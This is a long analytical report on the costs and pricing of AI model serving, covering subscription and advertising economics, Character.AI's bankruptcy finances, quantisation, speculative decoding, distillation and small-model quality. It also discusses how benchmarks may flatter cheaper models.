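Providers may leave their best and most expensive models out of flat-rate plans. Anthropic included Claude Fable 5 in its plans at launch in June 2026, but only until 22 June. After that, subscribers were to pay for it with metered credits unless the company found extra capacity. Its list price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, about double that of Claude Opus 4.8. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic suspended the model within days, so this arrangement was never tested.

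SemiAnalysis expects this split to last. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports the firm's prediction that companies could soon profitably offer models as good as Opus 4.8 for $20 a month, while the most advanced models might be available only through the API. The prediction depends on subscribers being content with older models. If they aren't, a company that leaves its newest model out of its flat-rate plan risks losing them to a competitor that includes it.

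### What an advertisement has to pay for

Limits and metering do little to cover the cost of users who pay nothing. Based on the estimates in the previous section, each free user cost OpenAI roughly $7 in 2025, and the company has turned to advertising to cover some of that.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, showing them to people on the free version and the Go plan. OpenAI says that it labels the advertisements clearly, that they don't influence answers and that advertisers can't see users' chats (杨, 2026, *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*, "ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue reaches $1 billion").

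ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that advertising had reached an annualised rate of $1 billion in under 200 days, and that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief as saying that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November).

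An annualised rate scales a short period's revenue up to a full year, so an annualised $1 billion is about $83 million a month. If about 5% of a billion weekly users pay, the other 950 million would need to bring in $6.65 billion a year to cover costs of $7 each.

| Date | Annualised advertising revenue | Per free user, per year | Share of a $7 serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2026 | $1 billion | $1.05 | 15% |
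| Before the holidays | $2 billion | $2.11 | 30% |
| After Cyber Monday | $3 billion | $3.16 | 45% |

The last row is the least reliable, because advertisers spend unusually heavily around Cyber Monday. The $7 is also a 2025 figure, and OpenAI hasn't published what a free user costs now. But OpenAI was still extending the service to new countries in the second half of the year, so the revenue came from fewer than 950 million people.

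The required $7 is about what Pinterest earned per monthly user in 2025, so ChatGPT could cover its free users' computing costs even if its advertising earned far less per user than Meta's.

Heavy users are good for an advertising-funded feed, but on a chatbot each extra message has a cost c. If a share s of messages carry an advertisement that earns r, heavier use adds to profit only when

> s × r > c

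If an advertisement earns 2.5 cents a view (r), as assumed earlier, and a free user's message costs 0.4 cents to serve (c), the lower limit for 2025, one message in six would need an advertisement. If advertisers paid only a cent per view, two in five would need one. The email reply with 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 2.7 cents to serve if m is 75%, which exceeds the 2.5 cents earned from one advertisement. An advertising-funded service therefore has good reason to limit long reasoning and to send free users' requests to small models.

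So far ChatGPT earns much less per message than Google does per search. $3 billion a year comes to about 0.23 cents per message if free users send 26 messages a week, as the average user did in 2025, while Google earned up to 4.5 cents per search. OpenAI argues that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation, and such goals also make search advertising valuable. But many chatbot requests, such as help with an email, give an advertiser nothing to sell. Shortly before the August announcement, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that the advertisements weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

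### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic promised in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertising beside conversations or within its answers, and 杨 notes that its first Super Bowl campaign mocked OpenAI's decision. Anthropic argued that people tell an assistant things they wouldn't type into a search engine, and that an advertisement next to a conversation about illness or grief would be out of place. It also said advertising might divide an assistant's loyalties, so that when someone mentions trouble sleeping, the assistant might try to sell them something instead of asking about stress or habits. Even advertisements kept apart from the answers would, it argued, give the company a reason to prolong conversations, when the most helpful one may be short.

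The last argument depends on cost, because a company gains from a longer conversation only if s × r is greater than c. While advertising brings in less than the messages cost, OpenAI loses money on every extra message. The incentive that worries Anthropic would appear once advertising brought in more than that. Anthropic's own ways of charging have drawbacks too. Flat-rate subscriptions are more profitable when subscribers use the product less, and a company that bills by the token earns more when its model writes more than necessary.

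The pledge also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and doesn't have hundreds of millions of free users to support. Anthropic acknowledged that other companies might reasonably decide differently, and it did not rule out changing its own policy.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters and imitations of famous ones. It charged $9.99 a month for extra features, added advertising in mid-2025 and started selling items inside the app in early 2026. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The sworn declaration of its chief executive, Colin Adams, describes its finances in unusual detail for a consumer AI service.

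Character.ai had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo adds that the declaration doesn't specify whether those numbers date from before or after the company began barring under-18s from open-ended chats in October 2025.

In August 2026 Character.AI earned $5.3 million, or 44 cents per monthly user, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. If every subscriber paid the full $9.99, it had about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's report on the declaration, gives computing costs of $56.1 million for January to August, or $7 million a month. That is about 58 cents per user per month, more than each user brought in.

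If a third of Character.AI's monthly users opened the app on a given day and spent two hours on it, computing cost about 0.05 cents per minute and revenue was 0.04 cents per minute. The computing cost was the same as Meta's entire cost of revenue per minute and a twentieth of the estimate for ChatGPT. Meta earned about 0.26 cents per minute, if its users spend an hour a day. By this measure, Character.AI was already cheap to run, but it earned much less per minute than an ordinary social network.

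Character.AI had tried to cut costs by moving to cheaper GPUs and adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own, Adams wrote. Its computing bill fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and $7 million in 2026, but the number of users fell too. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* gives 20 million monthly users in February 2025, which would put computing at about 50 cents per user per month that year. The cost per user apparently didn't fall, perhaps because the users who stayed were the heavier ones. According to Landymore's *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened* (2026), the company also added more advertisements, tightened usage limits and introduced cheaper models that users disliked.

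#### Computing and the lawsuits

CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots contributed to their teenage children's suicides or self-harm. In a court application, the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

Character.ai was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, so its total monthly costs were about $13.8 million. Computing cost $7 million, about half of that, though Rijo puts its share at 45%. Salaries and benefits averaged another $2.5 million a month. Those two items alone exceeded revenue by $4.2 million, so the company would have lost money even without legal bills. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, also reads the filings as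 showing that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

Computing costs alone don't explain the loss either. Even with free computing, the company would have lost about $1.5 million a month, because it spent roughly $4.3 million a month on everything else, including lawyers and marketing. The reported figures include no further breakdown of that spending.

The lawsuits probably did more damage indirectly. The company was losing $8 million a month, and its computing costs made it dependent on new investors, but Rijo reports that the legal and regulatory trouble frightened them away. Shutting out under-18s must also have reduced its users and revenue.

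Koebler's title extends the lesson to AI in general, and he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic differ from Character.AI mainly in being able to keep raising cash. The companies' accounts show a larger difference in computing costs relative to revenue. Character.AI spent about $1.32 on computing for each dollar it earned in August, compared with 65 cents on inference at OpenAI in 2025 and 58 cents on all computing at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps took in $150 million on phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier. Character.AI would have earned about a tenth of that if it had matched its best monthly revenue for three months.

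In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

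## Making the same model cheaper to run

Character.AI cut its computing bill partly by moving users to cheaper models, which they disliked. A company can also save money in ways users hardly notice, by running its existing model with less memory, less idle hardware or newer chips.

### Storing the model in fewer bits

Developers usually release a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes of memory each. Quantisation rounds them to fit in 8 or 4 bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the software divides the parameters into small groups and stores a separate scale for each group. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.7, the available values might run from −0.7 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, and a parameter of 0.34 would become 0.3.

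*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose 70 billion parameters take 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 at 4 bits. Suppose a provider runs it on two H100s, which together have 160 gigabytes of memory and cost $4 an hour. Each conversation's KV cache takes half a gigabyte, about enough for the 1,500-token email exchange. When the memory is full, each chip has to read all 80 of its gigabytes to add one token to every reply, which takes 24 milliseconds.

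| Bits per parameter | Parameters | Left for caches | Replies at once | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 20 GB | 40 | $0.67 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 90 GB | 180 | $0.15 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 125 GB | 250 | $0.11 |

These are best-case figures, because the calculation ignores the time the chips spend exchanging results. Going from 16 bits to 8 cuts the cost by over three quarters, while going from 8 to 4 cuts the remaining cost by only a little over a quarter. Most providers have probably already made the larger saving, since *Attn-QAT* (2026) describes 8-bit inference as widely adopted in commercial services.

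The measured speedup from storing parameters at 4 bits instead of 16 depends on what limits the chip. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collected published timings for models of 9 to 20 billion parameters. For a single user on an A100, Qwen2.5-14B wrote 46 tokens a second at 16 bits and 98 at 4 bits, or 2.1 times as many. With 256 replies at once on an H100, Gemma 3 12B ran only 2% faster at 4 bits. At that batch size, arithmetic limits the speed, and 4-bit storage doesn't reduce the arithmetic because the software first converts the parameters back to 16 bits.

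Newer chips can also do the arithmetic in 8 bits, which does help with large batches. Patil (2026) found in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* that on an H100, 8-bit arithmetic raised peak output by 31% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 69% to 74% for two mixture-of-experts models. The 74% gain cuts the cost per token by about 43%. The Llama model's advantage disappeared on the older A100, which has no hardware for this 8-bit format.

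Models lose little quality at 8 bits. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* summarises a study by Kurtic and colleagues that ran over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format, which spaces its values more finely near zero, caused no measurable loss, while 8-bit whole numbers reduced quality by 1% to 3%. Storing the parameters in 4 bits did about as well as 8 bits in many of the tests.

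Kadvani and colleagues found that 4-bit versions lost 0.4 to 1.4 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and up to about 4 points on school mathematics problems. Many of the smaller differences are within the tests' sampling error. Two publishers' mathematics scores for the same unquantised model, Qwen3-14B, differed by 21 points because the publishers set up the test differently.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also do arithmetic in 4 bits. This damages quality more, but *Attn-QAT* repairs the damage by training the model further while it runs in 4 bits, so that its parameters adjust to the rounding. The extra training costs money, which offsets some of the saving.

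### Letting a small model draft the reply

Speculative decoding uses some of the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. A much smaller model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model processes them all in a single pass, as it would a prompt. The server keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one the large model rejects, and replaces the rejected token with the large model's own choice.

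Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at a time and the large one accepts each with a probability of 80%. One pass of the large model then produces, on average:

> 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens

If drafting adds a fifth to the time of each pass, replies come 2.8 times as fast. With an acceptance rate of 50%, they come only 1.6 times as fast, so providers put a lot of work into the draft model.

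Some models produce their own drafts. DeepSeek's use an extra component that guesses several tokens ahead, a method called multi-token prediction. In *InferenceX v2*, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on nearly 1,000 GPUs, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found that this method cut the cost of DeepSeek-R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens on one Blackwell set-up, with no significant effect on accuracy. This 4.4-fold reduction is probably near the top of the range. The savings shrink with large batches, which leave the chip less idle arithmetic capacity for checking drafts. They are largest for services that promise fast replies and so have to keep their batches small.

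In principle, speculative decoding doesn't change the quality of the text, because the large model checks every token. Patel and colleagues warn, however, that a server set to accept tokens that only come close to the large model's choices can run very fast while its answers get worse.

### Reading less of the conversation

In the step called attention, a model uses the keys and values of earlier tokens, normally all of them for each new token. Sparse attention uses only a selection. In DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, a small indexer scores every earlier token and the model then reads only the 2,048 most relevant, which is about 2% of the cache in a 100,000-token conversation. This would cut Erdil's estimate of $6 per million output tokens for reading a cache of that length to about 12 cents, plus the cost of running the indexer, which still covers the whole conversation.

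DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp to match its previous model as closely as possible apart from the attention mechanism, reported similar scores, and cut its API prices by more than half. The price cut is consistent with the calculated savings, though it is weaker evidence than a measured running time. The method doesn't make the email reply cheaper, because the 1,500-token conversation has fewer tokens than the method selects.

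A provider can also quantise the cache. Halving its size would let twice as many conversations fit in the same space, but each chip would still take as long on every step. In *KIVI*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) stored keys and values in 2 bits and got 2.35 to 3.47 times as much output from the same GPU, with little loss of accuracy.

### Reading and writing on separate machines

Long prompts delay other users' replies on the same machine. At the input speed DeepSeek reported, a node takes 1.4 seconds to read a 100,000-token document. If it were also writing 700 replies, all of them would stall for that long. Servers can shorten each stall by reading the document in pieces between decode steps, but then neither reading nor writing runs at its best settings.

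Operators can instead run prefill and decode on separate groups of machines, as DeepSeek does. One group reads the prompt and sends the finished cache over the network to the other, which writes the reply. The model's calculations don't change, so quality shouldn't fall. In a test on 96 H100s that also spread the experts widely, the SGLang developers got up to five times the output of a simpler arrangement on the same chips.

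Patel and colleagues found that separation outperformed mixed machines at almost every speed on Nvidia's hardware, but only at low speeds with large batches on AMD's MI355X. On the MI355X, separation did even worse when combined with 4-bit arithmetic. They attribute this to AMD's software.

The savings in this section don't simply multiply. Quantised parameters and drafted tokens both reduce the time a chip spends reading memory, so a provider that has removed most of that time with one gains less from the other. Separate groups of machines also need enough traffic to keep both busy. Small providers may be better off without the extra machines and complexity, since Patil found that a lightly loaded server can cost 2.5 to 24 times as much per token as a full one, a bigger difference than any of these techniques makes.

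### Newer chips

Benchmarks that run the same model on several generations of hardware give the clearest evidence of how much better chips reduce costs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the H100 with the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Its requests have about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Its costs are averaged over both, so they look low beside the costs per output token given earlier.

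| Speed for each user | H100 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens a second | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 |
| 77 tokens a second | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 |
| 100 tokens a second | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 |

SemiAnalysis estimates that owning a GB200 costs a large cloud company $1.86 an hour, against $1.17 for an H100, but the GB200 costs less per token because it produces 11 to 32 times as many. Much of that increase comes from the wiring between GPUs. Patel and colleagues explain that GPUs within the cabinet exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 50 to 100 between ordinary servers. This lets all 72 GPUs share a single copy of a mixture-of-experts model, while separate servers would each have to read their own.

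The advantage depends on serving many requests at once. For the much larger DeepSeek-V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* lists costs at three speeds. At the slowest, the newer GB300 cabinet handles nearly 1,000 requests at once and costs $0.008 per million tokens, compared with $0.059 on ordinary B200 servers. At the two faster speeds, the cabinet handles five or fewer requests at once, and the B200 is slightly cheaper.

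These benchmarks use random text and no prompt caching, so real costs should be lower, although idle hours raise them. They also show how much software affects output on the same chip. Patel and colleagues report that output per B200 doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, as programmers improved the open-source SGLang software. Output on the older H200 stayed the same over those four months with Nvidia's own software, which was already close to the chip's limit. Software gains on a given chip eventually run out, but each new generation of chips makes further gains possible.

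That generation is Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Nvidia says it lowers the cost of a token by up to 35 times, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that figure. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Rubin GPU costs $3.61 an hour to own, about twice as much as a GB200, so it has to generate about twice as many tokens an hour just to match the GB200's cost per token.

### What OpenAI and Google saved

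The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's engineers had told colleagues they could more than halve the cost of running existing models. When they applied the new methods to ChatGPT for people without an account, serving those users at one point took only a couple of hundred GPUs.

The story comes from one unnamed person, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the engineers changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* points out that the number of GPUs before the change is also unknown, and that guests get very few of ChatGPT's features. But the figure is plausible. At the rate DeepSeek reported for its whole system, 200 GPUs could handle about 37 million exchanges a day, each with a 500-token reply. That is 1.4% of the messages ChatGPT received daily in mid-2025, and guests probably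 send a small share of the total. At $2 an hour each, the GPUs would cost $3.5 million a year.

The next month, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) credited its GPT-5.6 Sol model with rewriting much of the low-level GPU code, which cut total serving costs by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model and made token generation over 15% more efficient. If those two gains are separate, together they lower the cost by about 30%. The company says that better balancing of work between machines saved a lot more, but gives no number.

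Some of the savings were specific to agents. OpenAI's agent software cuts off a tool's output at 10,000 tokens by default, and it adds new material only at the end of the history. If it inserted a new instruction near the beginning, the machines would have to reprocess everything after that instruction instead of reading it from the cache.

Google's figure is larger. Its study of Gemini also reported that the energy used by the median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, from about 8 watt-hours to 0.24. Google attributes part of the drop to smaller distilled models rather than to running the same model more efficiently, and the median prompt may have gone to a different model by the end of the year. Energy is also a small part of the cost of a reply.

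### Prices for a fixed level of ability

Outsiders can't see providers' costs, so they usually track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given test score. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on the MMLU test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of about 280 times. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) found that the price of a given score fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks.

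Prices per token exaggerate the decline in cost, because newer models write many more tokens for each answer. To account for this, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied prices by the tokens each model used to complete a whole test. They found that the cost of achieving a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On the best-value models, it fell 5.3-fold a year for graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold for competition mathematics.

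They then tried to separate the causes. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The authors treated any faster fall among other models as the effect of competition. They took the contribution of hardware from an estimate that a given amount of chip performance gets 30% cheaper each year, and assigned the remainder to algorithms. Their results imply these yearly factors, which multiply to give the total:

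| Test | Hardware | Algorithms | Competition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

The hardware share looks too small. The GB200 cabinet reached customers about two and a half years after the H100, and even the lowest ratio between them, seven, means that costs more than halved each year. Part of that gain depends on software written for the cabinet, so it can't be cleanly divided between hardware and algorithms.

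Gundlach and colleagues also define "algorithms" broadly, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, all of which produce a different model. The model that reached GPT-3.5's score for 7 cents was a version of Google's Gemini with only 8 billion parameters. Du likewise credits architecture more than hardware, since DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design cut its arithmetic 18-fold, though it did not cut its cost 18-fold. These studies can't show how much of the decline came from running the same model more cheaply.

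### Why test scores may flatter the trend

Gundlach and colleagues based their main estimate on models that set a new best price or score. Including all the models roughly halves the estimated rate of price decline. A customer who needs a model that is good at many things will see a rate closer to the lower figure, because the cheapest model on one test is often tuned for that kind of question.

The price of reaching the highest range of scores in graduate-level science fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest range. For programming agents, the kind of work that costs providers the most, the estimated decline on SWE-bench Verified is 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate rests on 13 data points, which are consistent with no decline at all.

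The same problem affects tests of quantisation. Patel and colleagues note that developers often adjust compressed models using the popular mathematics tests, so the scores hold up even though users notice a difference. One of the Gemma versions that Kadvani and colleagues examined had been adjusted on questions from the same subject its publisher then tested it on.

### Price cuts and cost cuts

In the summer of 2026, the day after describing its 20% and 15% gains, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest model, by 80% (OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026)), far more than its stated costs had fallen. It cut the price of Terra, the mid-range model, by 20% and left the price of Sol, the largest, unchanged.

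If those two gains were the only savings on Luna, its cost fell by 30%, and the new price covers that cost only if the margin on the old price was at least 71%. If the original margin was 75%, as assumed earlier for subscriptions, the new margin would be 13%. The unmeasured saving from balancing work between machines would raise it. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also links the cut, which came only three weeks after the model's launch, to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

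Luna's price fell again in September, to 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Luna's output price had been $6 per million tokens in early July, so it fell 12-fold in about eleven weeks, while the model's test scores improved. No published reduction in serving costs is nearly as large.

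Outsiders can learn just as little about cost from the prices charged for speed. OpenAI charges twice the normal price to run Sol up to 2.5 times as fast. In February, Anthropic offered about the same speed-up on Claude Opus 4.6 for 6 to 12 times the normal price, according to Patel and colleagues.

### Dearer flagships, memory and rented chips

Over the same period the best models became more expensive. GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Popular AI (2026) calculates in *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* that this was 2.5 times the price of the previous top model. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in 2025, had cost an eighth as much for input and a fifth as much for output. In November the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out at $8 and $40, the same as Claude Fable 5.2, and the price of cached input fell from $1 to 40 cents (Willison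 (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

Even after those cuts, the email reply costs 2.8 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 0.6 cents on GPT-5, and the 40-step agent task costs $2.09, compared with 50 cents. The mid-range GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, close to GPT-5's prices, and is a much better model than GPT-5.

A lower price per token doesn't always lower the bill either. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At the highest effort setting, the drawing cost 63 cents on GPT-6 Astra and 89 cents on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model's tokens were 20% cheaper, so it must have generated about 75% more of them. One setting lower, the cost fell from 34 cents on the older model to 18 cents on the newer one. These are single drawings, and a second attempt might cost quite different amounts, but Gundlach and colleagues found the same thing on a larger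 scale. The cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

Memory prices are putting upward pressure on hardware costs. Ordinary memory had been getting cheaper until 2025, but in January 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 55% to 60% in one quarter as manufacturers gave priority to AI servers. Every server needs ordinary memory alongside its GPUs, and providers often store cached conversations in it.

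Companies without enough chips of their own also pay more than the benchmarks assume. An H100 costs a large cloud company $1.17 an hour to own, but rented for up to $3.90 in the second quarter of 2026. At that rent, a provider would get less than a third as many tokens for its money as it would by owning the chip. Anthropic paid roughly 50% extra for short-term capacity in the third quarter, which would cancel the 30% saving that OpenAI got from its new code and draft model.

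## Smaller and distilled models, and sending easy requests to them

Most of the methods in the previous section get more out of the hardware without changing the model. A provider can also switch to a smaller model, which does less arithmetic for each token and needs less memory, but usually contains less knowledge and makes more mistakes. Developers recover some of the lost quality by training the small model to imitate a large one. Providers can also send the small model only the easy requests.

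### Why a smaller model costs less

The arithmetic a model does for each token is proportional to its number of active parameters. In an ordinary model all parameters are active, so Llama 3.1 8B does about a ninth as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3.1 70B.

The cost falls by less than that. In the earlier best-case example, two H100s held the 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits and generated 180 replies at once, at $0.15 per million output tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model fits on one H100 with 72 gigabytes to spare. Its KV cache is also smaller, because it has 32 layers instead of 80, so the email exchange takes about 0.2 gigabytes instead of half a gigabyte. The chip can generate about 360 replies at once, at just under $0.04 per million output tokens. The cost falls only to a quarter of the larger model's because the chip now spends most of its time reading caches, which shrink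 less than the parameters do.

An ordinary model with 32 billion parameters does almost as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. But the ordinary model needs only about a twentieth of the memory, which helps a company with too few users to fill a serving system as large as DeepSeek's. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model does nearly twice R1's arithmetic, and Erdil estimates that serving one costs $0.27 per million tokens, about what DeepSeek spends on R1.

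### Learning from a larger model

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Distillation uses the large model's probabilities as the answers the small model should learn. Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the", and only three words can follow:

| Next word | Large model (p) | Small model (q) | p × ln(p ÷ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 |
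| mat | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 |
| roof | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 |

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the sum of the last column:

> loss = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q) = 0.085

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If training moves the small model's probabilities to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the loss falls to 0.023, and it reaches zero when the two models' probabilities match. Ordinary training uses only the word that actually came next. If that word was "sofa", the example gives no information about how likely "mat" is compared with "roof", while the large model's probabilities show that "mat" is twice as likely.

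Only someone who can run the large model can see all the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Customers of a closed model usually get only its text, so they have to train a small model on its written answers. For reasoning models, these may include the reasoning steps. Developers can also train small models on the answers of their own large models, and Epoch AI cites this kind of imitation as a leading example of how smaller models come to match older, larger ones.

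A small model trained on finished answers learns to continue from the large model's mostly correct working, but in use it has to continue from its own. If it makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation, its training may not have included any text that recovers from such a mistake. On-policy distillation addresses this problem, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. The small model writes its own attempt, the large model calculates its probabilities for the next word at every point in that attempt, and training moves the small model's probabilities towards the large model's. The large model only has to read the attempt, which takes much less chip time than writing its own answer.

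On-policy methods usually swap p and q in the formula, so that the small model's probabilities set the weights. In the example, this barely changes the loss, which becomes 0.092. But if the small model gave "roof" no probability and divided the rest between "sofa" and "mat" in the right proportions, the original loss would be infinite and the reversed one only 0.105. The reversed loss therefore lets a model too small to learn everything leave out unlikely continuations and concentrate on common ones.

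Comparing probabilities for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of computation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that reduces this by comparing only the few tokens to which the small model gives the highest probabilities. Comparing only two tokens would leave out "roof" in the example, although the small model gives it twice the probability it should. The most common version, which also takes the least computation, checks only the token the small model chose.

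*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes a method that needs no larger model because it uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher copy is given the correct solution when it evaluates an attempt, while the student copy is given only the question. This improves the model without making it smaller, so it suits a developer who already has a small model and a supply of solved problems.

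### How much quality a small model loses

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 gives an unusually clear comparison, because it includes the large model, its distilled versions and all their sizes. The company trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. These are the scores of the ones built on Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming problems |
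|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 80% | 72% | 66% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 32 billion | 73% | 62% | 57% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 14 billion | 70% | 59% | 53% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 7 billion | 56% | 49% | 38% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 29% | 34% | 17% |

The 14-billion-parameter model does under 40% of R1's arithmetic and scores 10 to 13 points lower. The 7-billion-parameter model does a fifth of the arithmetic and scores 22 to 28 points lower. The smallest model scores not far above guessing on the science test, which offers four choices per question. Distillation still helped a lot. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers, it scored 47% on the mathematics test, compared with 73% for the distilled version.

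OpenAI's August 2025 figures for the GPT-5 family cover more kinds of work. The company doesn't publish the models' sizes or say how it trained the smaller ones. Output cost $10 per million tokens on GPT-5, $2 on GPT-5 mini and 40 cents on GPT-5 nano.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 95% | 91% | 85% |
| Graduate-level science | 86% | 82% | 71% |
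| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75% | 71% | 55% |
| Agent serving a shop's customers | 81% | 78% | 62% |
| Agent solving phone customers' faults | 97% | 74% | 36% |
| Obscure facts, without web search | 55% | 22% | 11% |

GPT-5 mini costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5 and scored within 4 points of it on the first four tests. It scored 23 points lower on the phone-fault test, where an agent has to guide a customer through a long series of checks, and 33 points lower on the test of obscure facts. A small model has fewer parameters for storing facts that appear only a few times in its training text.

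Web search can make up for some of this. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) compared a large model, Sol, and a small one, Luna, on financial, medical and legal questions that needed factual detail. Sol gave answers with at least one factual error 68% less often than an earlier model did, and Luna 62% less often. Luna therefore gave about a fifth more faulty answers than Sol, but its input price was at most a twentieth of Sol's. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself and had just made Luna the default for free users, so it had a reason to present Luna well.

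Companies that sell both large and small models broadly agree on which work suits the small ones. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* recommends its small model for classification, summaries, live chat, form filling, small code edits and well-defined steps delegated by a larger model. It recommends the larger Opus for complex programming or office work. OpenAI suggests its small models for classifying customer messages, analysing documents in bulk and routine programming. These are recommendations rather than measurements, but Anthropic's carry some weight because it would earn more per request by recommending Opus for everything. Classification and extraction are also undemanding, since the text already contains the answer and the model writes only a few words.

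Requests unlike any of the training examples are harder to test. The closest evidence in these figures comes from R1's smaller versions. They lost more on programming problems and science than the 32-billion-parameter version lost on competition mathematics, which has a great many practice questions.

### Do benchmarks flatter small models?

Epoch AI suspects that they do, and the GPT-5 figures partly support this. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini is smallest on the tests that developers quote most often, and largest on tests of phone troubleshooting and obscure facts. A customer who looked only at the mathematics and SWE-bench scores would expect the small model to be able to replace the large one almost everywhere.

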